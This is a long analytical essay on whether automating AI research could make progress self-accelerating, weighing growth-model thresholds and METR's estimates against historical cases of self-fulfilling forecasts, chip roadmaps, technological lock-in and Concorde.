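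- More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute (elasticity b), and a more capable model helps to find further improvements (elasticity c).

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, here b · c for the loop through capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b · c > 1

The sum plays the same role as φ in the simple growth equation. If it is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. If a is 0.4, b is 2 and c is 0.2, the sum is 0.8, and progress slows unless outside inputs grow. If better models raise c to 0.35, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although neither loop alone would be enough to cause this.

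Acceleration could therefore sustain itself while people still did some of the AI research, and it could fail even after AI did all of it if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

### A threshold of 15%

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, AI agents and computer experiments into one quantity called research effort. They rewrite the condition as three factors whose product must exceed 1.

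| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth of research effort | 1 | Efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did staff and the compute for experiments |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | 6.5 | Slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of training compute |
| Effect of capability on research effort | Not measured | Must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15 |

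The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Each additional point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds one point, so research productivity has to grow at least as fast as algorithmic efficiency.

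Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

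The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It is self-assessed and covers only people's own tasks, which are just part of research effort. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2% to 4% per point. In May 2026, METR criticised another staff survey, in an Anthropic risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

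An average over 16 points can also mask an increase in the gain per point. If productivity grew 1.5-fold over the first eight points and reached fourfold by the end of the last eight, the recent gain would be about 13% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

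The threshold is also uncertain. They list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table changes only this input and keeps their other values.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
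| 3-fold | Initial training (the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. The threshold is higher if research effort is growing faster than the rate used in the calibration, because each unit of effort then yields less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

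Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute does not explain, so estimates of it also depend on estimates of compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. If those estimates are too high, algorithms have improved faster than researchers think and the threshold is lower; the reverse is true if they are too low.

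Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing factor without surveys. If a company allocates its research budget optimally, the effect of capability on research effort equals the share spent on running AI agents, multiplied by an exponent that measures how much a better agent is worth compared with more agents. Older estimates of the exponent range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, the effect would reach the threshold only if agents took about half of all research spending, and no company publishes that share.

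### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The elasticities may change. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on research in any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

People are one possible bottleneck, since agents may write and run experiments well but be poor at choosing which ones to run. Compute is another possible bottleneck. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training runs that did not directly produce a released model. If agents propose ten times as many ideas but the company can test no more than before, most will have to wait to be tested. A study of whether AI companies can replace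 experiments with more researchers was inconclusive.

Compute may also limit the gains from better algorithms. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until companies had more compute. But perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept enlarging their runs. With fixed compute, they might look for other algorithms, as university laboratories already do.

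There is less agreement about data. One view is that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that some of these gains, such as those from filtering out poor text, can happen only once. Another is that better algorithms get more out of the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less. AI systems could also help make new training material.

If AI improves only some parts of the process, growth may speed up only temporarily. Suppose a training run has two parts that use 50 units of compute each, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and cutting it by a factor of a hundred reduces the total to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double this way, however much that part improves. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already runs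 at half of the hardware's top speed can only get twice as fast.

METR observed something similar when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that more copies of the same AI cannot simply replace better ideas.

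### Efficiency and capability

The usual growth models add up research effort as if quality and quantity were interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

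AI's efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough for progress to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same compute over them, so the automated workforce does not grow.

Tadepalli measures the returns for efficiency and capability, meaning the number of times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. He measures capability as the most research that people could support if compute were unlimited. Returns above 1 sustain acceleration. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, based mainly on the falling amount of compute that models need to reach a given score on a science test, and 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons and the lengths of research tasks. He also estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates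 about 60% of the work that people still do.

He then drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so even faster growth in time horizons would have little effect on the result. Better measurements of efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs together.

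This is compatible with a loop that is still too weak. Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, in which AI does nearly all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop so far. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it may overstate how easily acceleration occurs.

### Loops through revenue and chips

More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips, data and experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of these economic loops adds to that of the research loop, so if the research loop has 60% of the necessary strength, the economic loops have to supply only the other 40%. The economic loops are slower, however, because companies have to build data centres and power supplies. So far, investors have funded most of the companies' spending because revenue does not cover it.

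Tom Davidson, who published an early formal model of AI takeoff in 2023, later joined three economists to study these loops across a whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of tasks in other sectors are. Growth in the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and his colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

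Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a subjective probability that each loop would sustain acceleration once AI has automated the research. The probability is about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips.

An acceleration inside AI companies might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and are all that the research loop needs, from broad ones, which produce economic value. They expect AI to progress fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

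Aghion and colleagues point out that the fastest computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016 without any acceleration in economic growth. Essential things that improve slowly limit output. Power plants are one example, because physics limits their efficiency. Rapid innovation could also weaken the incentive to innovate. If each invention replaced the last one immediately, nobody would earn enough from an invention to pay for the human part of the work. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of the literature that automating production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating R&D may not do so on its own.

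### How much AI already speeds up its own development

In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic that drew on internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own work and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The speed-up is clear only in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models.

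Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for a forecast. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

Progress can double in speed without the acceleration being self-sustaining. While companies keep adding staff and compute, even a weak research loop makes progress faster. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, where s is the strength of the loop, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is s = 1. Below it, the loop eventually multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − s).

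| Strength of the loop (s) | Speed of progress while staff and compute keep growing | If staff and compute stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Progress slows |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast | Progress slows |
| 0.5 | Twice as fast | Progress slows |
| 0.75 | 4 times as fast | Progress slows |
| Above 1 | Rises without limit | Progress keeps accelerating |

METR's central estimate corresponds to a strength of about 0.5, and its range to roughly 0.25 to 0.67. The 9% figure gives a little under 0.6. The two estimates roughly agree despite using quite different evidence, though both concern Anthropic. The formula assumes that progress has had time to settle at its new speed. If the loop is still getting stronger, the measured speed lags behind and the true strength is higher than the formula gives.

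Other measures also show AI taking on more of the work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude has led 26% of its AI research and development since August 2026 and takes part in more than 90%. Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues show that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but the comparison of decisions weakens the argument that only people have the judgment research requires.

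### Thorstad's objections and the evidence since

Thorstad wrote before nearly all of these data existed. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth could stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. He thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would face the same problem, as Aghion and colleagues also note, although they might cope better with the growing amount that a researcher has to know. The evidence from AI confirms that ideas get harder to find, but not that this must prevent acceleration. If AI did all the research, returns to research above 1 would be enough to outweigh the rising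 difficulty. Tadepalli lists published central estimates for software that run from 0.83 in computer chess to 1.89 in language models. These direct estimates lie so close to the threshold that Thorstad's examples from medicine and farming cannot settle the question.

His second argument is that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. By the same arithmetic, if Claude did its 26% of the work at Anthropic instantly and everything else took as long as before, research there would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's larger estimate implies that AI also speeds up much of the work that people lead. Bottlenecks have therefore not stopped the acceleration so far, but a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up would require AI to take over nearly all the remaining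 work.

Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow AI, as they have slowed the shrinking of transistors. Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The world's stock of AI computing power was still growing about 3.3-fold a year, however, in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Physical limits are a strong argument against endless growth in hardware but a weaker one against a feedback loop in software. In an estimate that Tadepalli uses, better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons and extra compute for the other 54%, so a shortage of chips would still slow progress.

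Thorstad's last objection is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure that grew exponentially. METR has since supplied one, its time horizons, although they cover mostly software tasks.

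Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. A chess rating rises by 400 points when a player's odds of winning increase tenfold, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rises linearly while effective compute grows exponentially, as Thorstad would expect, and Cunningham and colleagues build this relationship into their calibration. On any scale, acceleration depends on how much more research gets done with each point gained.

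## Expectations, competition and shared targets

The chip industry kept up with Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 by raising its research effort 18-fold. The growth models take that effort as given, so they don't explain why competing firms kept funding enough research to keep the trend nearly steady. One likely reason is that the firms expected the trend to continue and planned accordingly.

### From forecast to timetable

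In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that Moore later calculated that the number had risen about 65,000-fold between 1960 and 1975. Smaller components accounted for a factor of 32, larger chips for 20 and cleverer design for about 100. He thought engineers had nearly run out of clever designs, so in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry beat that forecast by quadrupling the capacity of memory chips every three years, and people began to quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months.

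The economist Kenneth Flamm argues that nothing in physics required this pace. Companies believed Moore's law was roughly right, saw it hold and scheduled their products by it. Each company kept to that schedule, though it was not necessarily the most profitable one, because it expected its competitors to do so and feared falling behind. Moore came to a similar view. Van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore said the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

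Around 1990 the custom became a written plan. A US defence advisory board had warned in 1987 that American chip makers were losing ground, and the government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American firms with a budget of $200 million a year. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives an insiders' history of what followed. In 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government drew up a plan called MicroTech 2000, which would bring chip technology forward by about one generation by 2000. Many in the industry thought this possible but doubted it would be profitable.

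In November 1992 about 200 specialists, chaired by Moore, wrote a slower, 15-year plan. Eleven working groups worked out what each generation of chips would require. They also divided the cost of processing a silicon wafer, allowing 35% for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. About 300 people updated this roadmap in 1994. Many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years, but nobody could get agreement on a slower pace, so the organisers assumed it would last.

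The table compares the two plans with the dates on which the industry introduced each generation, as Flamm gives them.

| Smallest feature, in micrometres | MicroTech 2000 (1991) | Roadmap of 1992 | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.12 to 0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The industry ended up three years ahead of the roadmap and only one year behind the plan that many had thought uneconomic, so the 1992 forecast did not fulfil itself. SEMATECH had meanwhile adopted the goal of a new generation every two years instead of three. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the acceleration came from coordinated research and how much from the announcement of this goal, which gave suppliers reason to expect a faster cycle. Competition from Korean and Taiwanese firms also contributed.

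In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), Flamm adds that chip makers from all the main producing countries later joined the process, and that a special American law gave such consortia limited protection from antitrust rules. He helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, so he is not a neutral judge of its success.

Participants in the 1999 roadmap called for a return to the three-year cycle, but firms ignored them. A shared target apparently set a minimum pace rather than a maximum.

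### A game in which nobody invests alone

A chip maker cannot produce a new generation of chips until other firms have developed the machines and materials for it. Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that this is partly why Intel, which Moore co-founded, promoted Moore's law and helped set up the roadmaps. The law and the roadmaps let Intel set the pace for its suppliers and helped it outcompete other chip makers.

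Suppose a chip maker and an equipment maker must each spend $4 billion to prepare for the next generation. If both are ready on time, each earns $10 billion. If only one is ready, it earns nothing. The table gives one firm's profit in billions of dollars.

| | The other firm invests | The other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | 6 | −4 |
| This firm waits | 0 | 0 |

Whether both firms invest or both wait, neither gains by switching alone. The same costs and physics can therefore lead to either steady progress or none, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Investing is worthwhile if the other firm is more than 40% likely to invest.

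The requirement is much stricter when more firms are involved. If the chip maker needs ten suppliers to be ready, and each decides independently, the chip maker must be about 91% confident in each one, because 0.91 to the tenth power is about 0.4. A public timetable can supply that confidence even if it contains no new technical knowledge, but not if suppliers doubt that the technology will work.

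### MacKenzie's self-fulfilling trend

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie makes a similar argument about technology in general. He argues that steady improvement never has momentum of its own, and that it persists partly because technologists and others believe it will. He is objecting to some economists' description of such improvement as a "natural trajectory".

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, most people in the field expected speeds to rise tenfold every five years. This expectation determined the design of the ETA10. Its designer told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

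Designers also aimed for the expected speed rather than the highest possible one, because a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few customers would pay over $20 million. This helps explain a trend's regularity, since designers can take fewer risks with the rest of the machine when components improve quickly and work harder on it when components improve slowly.

Robert Merton's bank run is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Jedlička relates it to the Thomas theorem of 1928, which holds that people's interpretation of a situation has real consequences because they act on it. Withdrawals alone can ruin a bank, but chip makers who believe in a smaller transistor still have to make one that works.

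Expectations can help bring about an outcome that people do not want. MacKenzie's example is the improving accuracy of nuclear missiles. Some people thought it dangerous because accurate missiles make a first strike more attractive, but they did not oppose it because they assumed nobody could stop it, and their inaction helped it continue.

### When a race starts itself

Vernor Vinge made a similar argument about superhuman machines. In Fisher and Severini's summary, he thought the advantage of building them would be so large that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini reply that the belief itself creates much of the pressure, so if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is.

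Whether beliefs about rivals matter depends on what a firm gains by getting ahead. The table shows one firm's profit when it and a rival each choose between a slow and a fast schedule.

| This firm's choice | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 |
| Fast, with a small prize for leading | 5 | 4 |
| Fast, with a large prize for leading | 9 | 4 |

With a small prize, both firms do best if both are slow. But a firm does better to be fast if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to be fast. This resembles Flamm's explanation of why no chip maker dared to slow down, although slower cycles might have raised everyone's profits. With a large prize, being fast is better whatever the rival does, as Vinge supposed.

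In the second case, mutual suspicion is unnecessary, which seems to weaken Fisher and Severini's point. However, nobody has yet won the prize for superhuman AI, so the 9 in the table is itself a forecast. A company that overestimates the value of being first will race just as hard as one that estimates it correctly. It doesn't have to think success inevitable either. If the prize is worth 100 times the cost of trying, a 2% chance is enough to justify the attempt. Belief can therefore start a race on weak evidence, but the race confirms the forecast only if the technology turns out to be possible. (Whether governments can change the payoffs is a separate question.)

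### Money that arrives before the results

Expectations also affect how much money and talent a technology attracts. In January 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion, more than a hundred times OpenAI's 2024 revenue, on American data centres over four years. Even if not all of the money is spent, makers of chips and power equipment can use the announcement, like a roadmap, to decide what to prepare for. AI companies have also used investors' money to roughly triple their research staff and experimental computing power every year, according to figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

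Governments add to the demand. Jedlička describes a network of large technology companies, banks, venture funds and state agencies that treats AI as essential to American military and economic leadership, while the Chinese state also puts vast resources into AI. Each side's spending gives the other a reason to continue.

Chip makers could pay for much of their research out of sales. AI companies that rely on investors are more exposed to a loss of confidence, which makes them more like Merton's bank, which failed because its depositors believed it would. If a company spends $30 billion a year and earns $10 billion, investors who lose confidence can force it to cut spending by two thirds, however capable its latest model is.

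Extra computing power accounts for a little over half of the growth in METR's time horizons. If companies stopped adding it and algorithms kept improving at the same speed, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about eight. It would probably lengthen further, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

These figures show that investors are funding AI's growth based on their expectations. Those expectations could be justified, since investors may be responding to real progress. A fair test of whether expectations themselves drive growth would be a case in which they changed and the technology did not, but there has not yet been one in AI.

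### Computing before the roadmaps

A longer record shows how much of a trend can happen without a shared target. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 235 machines and manual methods by inflation-adjusted cost per unit of computing power. It uses addition speed for early calculators and standard test programs for modern computers. The table converts the paper's growth rates into ordinary yearly percentages.

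| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve | Shared forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century | None |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years | None published |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years | None published |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years | Moore's first forecast |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years | Informal timetable |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years | Informal, then roadmaps |
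| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years | Roadmaps |

By these rates, the cost of computing fell about 6,000-fold in the twenty years before Moore published his prediction. Costs fell slightly more slowly after 1995 than in the decade before, so the roadmaps made no visible difference either. Shared targets were therefore unnecessary for rapid progress in computing. The estimates for early machines may contain large errors, and Kurzweil's data show much faster progress before 1945 than Nordhaus found, but neither problem affects the comparison between the 1950s and the 1990s.

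The series also gives some support to MacKenzie. After 1945, the rate at which the cost of computing fell varied almost threefold between decades, while transistors per chip, which firms used as a target, followed a much smoother path. Some of the variation in cost may come from comparing very different machines, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### What belief can and cannot supply

Expectations explain the timing of chip generations fairly well. In Flamm's model, each generation packs four times as many components onto a chip only 1.4 times as large, so the cost per component falls to 35% of its previous level. That cost falls by 30% a year if a new generation arrives every three years, and by 41% a year if one arrives every two. But the prices of memory chips and processors fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s. Flamm attributes much of the difference to temporary causes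 such as fierce competition and swings in demand, so even a real change in the timetable explains only part of the faster fall in prices.

Expectations also help to explain why spending on chip research kept rising. If firms fix the pace of improvement and spend whatever it takes to maintain it, their budgets rise as progress gets harder, while the curve stays straight. But a growing market could have had the same effect. Chip making rose from 0.09% of American output in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997, and some firms spent a fixed share of revenue on research. For Cray Research, which made supercomputers, the share was 15%. Research at such firms grows with sales whether or not anyone has a target.

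Belief in a technology leads to more attempts to develop it, but their chance of success depends on nature and on existing knowledge. If five independent routes to a new technology each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%, and if the technology is impossible, it is zero however many firms try.

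Chip makers benefited from having several plausible ways to meet their targets. At workshops in 1987 and 1988 they considered using X-rays to print features of 0.35 micrometres, and only in 1994 did they decide to extend the existing ultraviolet method to that size instead. They kept to the timetable without knowing in advance which method would meet it. Other shared targets failed, even within the roadmaps. In 1992 the participants listed silicon wafers 400 millimetres across as an option from 1998, but the industry moved to 300 millimetres and stayed there.

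*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computing has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, even after counting new types of chip and cloud computing. When the slowdown began, the industry had been publishing roadmaps for over twenty years. Intel, which had more invested in Moore's law than any other company, planned its 10-nanometre generation for about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019.

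Nuclear power had at least as much official faith behind it. That faith got many reactors built, but it did not make them cheap.

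## How societies redirect or stop a technology

Forecasts of a singularity usually assume that technology will keep developing whatever most people think of it. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In the strong version that Jedlička describes, technology also dictates how society changes. The weak version accepts that society influences technology but holds that technical momentum has more influence. Vinge's early forecast was close to the strong version. Nick Bostrom was more cautious. Fisher and Severini note that he made his forecast conditional on superintelligence being possible and current trends in development continuing. Voters, regulators, customers and protesters partly determine whether those trends continue.

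### The bicycle and its riders

Determinism's main rival is the social construction of technology, whose founding statement is *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984). The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker took the bicycle as their example. The usual bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel, which made it fast but easy to fall from. Athletic young men liked it, partly for the danger, while many women and older riders thought it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretative flexibility for this kind of disagreement about what a device is for, and so about what would improve it. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* counts producers and even anti-cyclists among the groups that mattered. The disagreement ends in closure, when people stop treating the design as an open question.

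The air tyre shows how closure can happen. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, John Dunlop saw the tyre as a cure for vibration. Sports cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. Riders accepted it because it solved a different problem, how to go faster.

The bicycle's history is good evidence against the idea that technology improves along a single path, but it also shows a limit on social choice. Riders could decide that speed mattered more than comfort, but their preferences did not determine which tyres were faster. Organisations can still reject a faster design. In 1933 a cyclist on a recumbent, a bicycle ridden lying back, beat the record for the distance covered in an hour. The International Cycling Union excluded recumbents from its races and records the next year, and they have stayed marginal.

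### Early luck and lock-in

Small early events can also settle which technology wins. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. Each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. People arrive one at a time in random order and choose whichever technology is better for them at that moment. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B.

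Suppose the technology a person naturally prefers is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 7.5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. The table shows seven arrivals.

| Arrival | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
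| 5 | R | 13 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 11.5 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | S | 12.5 | 11 | A | 5 |

The sixth person would have preferred B but chooses A, as does everyone afterwards, because a lead of three locks the market in. If the three S types had arrived first, B would have led by three and all seven people would have chosen B.

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, two technologies compete for adopters, and the lead is a random walk until one is three adopters ahead. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first person chooses A, A's chance rises to two thirds. On average, the market locks in to one technology after nine adoptions. Somebody who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. If technologies became less attractive as more people adopted them, as hydroelectric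 power does once engineers have used the best dam sites, the two would share the market and early luck would average out.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everybody has the same tastes, and A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first person sensibly takes A, which makes A better for the second, and everyone after that has good reason to choose A too. The twentieth person gets 29 from A, but would have got 46 from B if the first nineteen had chosen it. A subsidy of a little over 2 would have led the first person to choose B, but the twentieth would need more than 21. For this reason Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, doubts that small taxes or subsidies can undo lock-in.

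Margolis and Liebowitz (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, object that harmful lock-in is rare. They separate three claims about path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events. The first is that history matters but does no harm, as when a country drives on the left. The second is that people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. The third is that people had a better, feasible alternative and failed to take it. Only the third describes a market failure that someone could have corrected, and Margolis and Liebowitz think it requires implausible assumptions.

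Their objection is reasonable in the example above, because an investor who knew that B would improve faster could buy the rights to it, pay the first adopters to use it and earn the money back later. Arthur ruled this out by assuming that both technologies are open to all and that nobody can set their prices. Real inventors often hold patents, so lasting mistakes should be rarer than in his model. But investors seldom know how fast an undeveloped technology would improve.

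Arthur's favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, is weaker than it looks. He repeated a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster, but Liebowitz and Margolis showed that much of the evidence for Dvorak came from its inventor, and that a government test in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists.

### The railway gauge

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better example, because a railway gains from using the same gauge as its neighbours. George Stephenson brought a gauge of about 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways to early public railways. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that new lines nearly always used the same gauge as the lines they connected with, even when their engineers favoured a different one.

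Britain's Great Western Railway used a gauge of about seven feet, and its trains were faster than those on the narrower gauge in official trials in 1845. But Britain had roughly seven times as many miles of the narrower track, and the Gauge Act of 1846 made it the standard for most new lines. North America had six gauges in wide use at various times in the fifty years after 1830. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, simulated how neighbouring railways influence one another and concluded that chance events, reinforced by feedback, decided both the standards and the size of the regions that shared them.

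Jedlička attributes the American standard gauge largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War. That can only be part of the explanation, because the war ended in 1865 and most southern railways kept their five-foot gauge for another 21 years. Gross recounts that southern railways stopped their trains on 31 May 1886, and within 36 hours workers had narrowed 13,000 miles of track to a compatible width. No company could profitably have abandoned the five-foot gauge on its own, but the change was quick once they all agreed to it.

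Early choices fixed the width of railway track, but railways spread and trains got faster on every gauge. This kind of lock-in determines which version of a technology people get, but it is little evidence of whether the technology as a whole will slow down or stop.

### Supersonic passenger flight

Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster. Britain and France's Concorde flew about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Airlines took options on more than 70 in the 1960s, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it, and they operated 14. Congress ended funding for an American rival in 1971, after a campaign over cost, noise and damage to the ozone layer.

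The order of events helps to separate the causes. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land that spring, and oil prices rose sharply the next winter. So the most important customers already thought the cost prohibitive before either event, though they could probably see the ban coming. The ban left the Atlantic open, yet no other airline bought Concorde for ocean routes. Local opposition kept it out of New York until late 1977, and winning that dispute brought no new orders.

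Concorde's underlying problem was its high drag at cruising speed. Its wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, against about seventeen for a Boeing 747, so it needed far more fuel to carry the same weight. Regulation raised costs further by closing overland routes, which shrank the market. If the makers had built 320 aircraft instead of 20, a typical experience curve would have cut the cost of building the last one by about 60%, but passengers would still have had to pay for the fuel.

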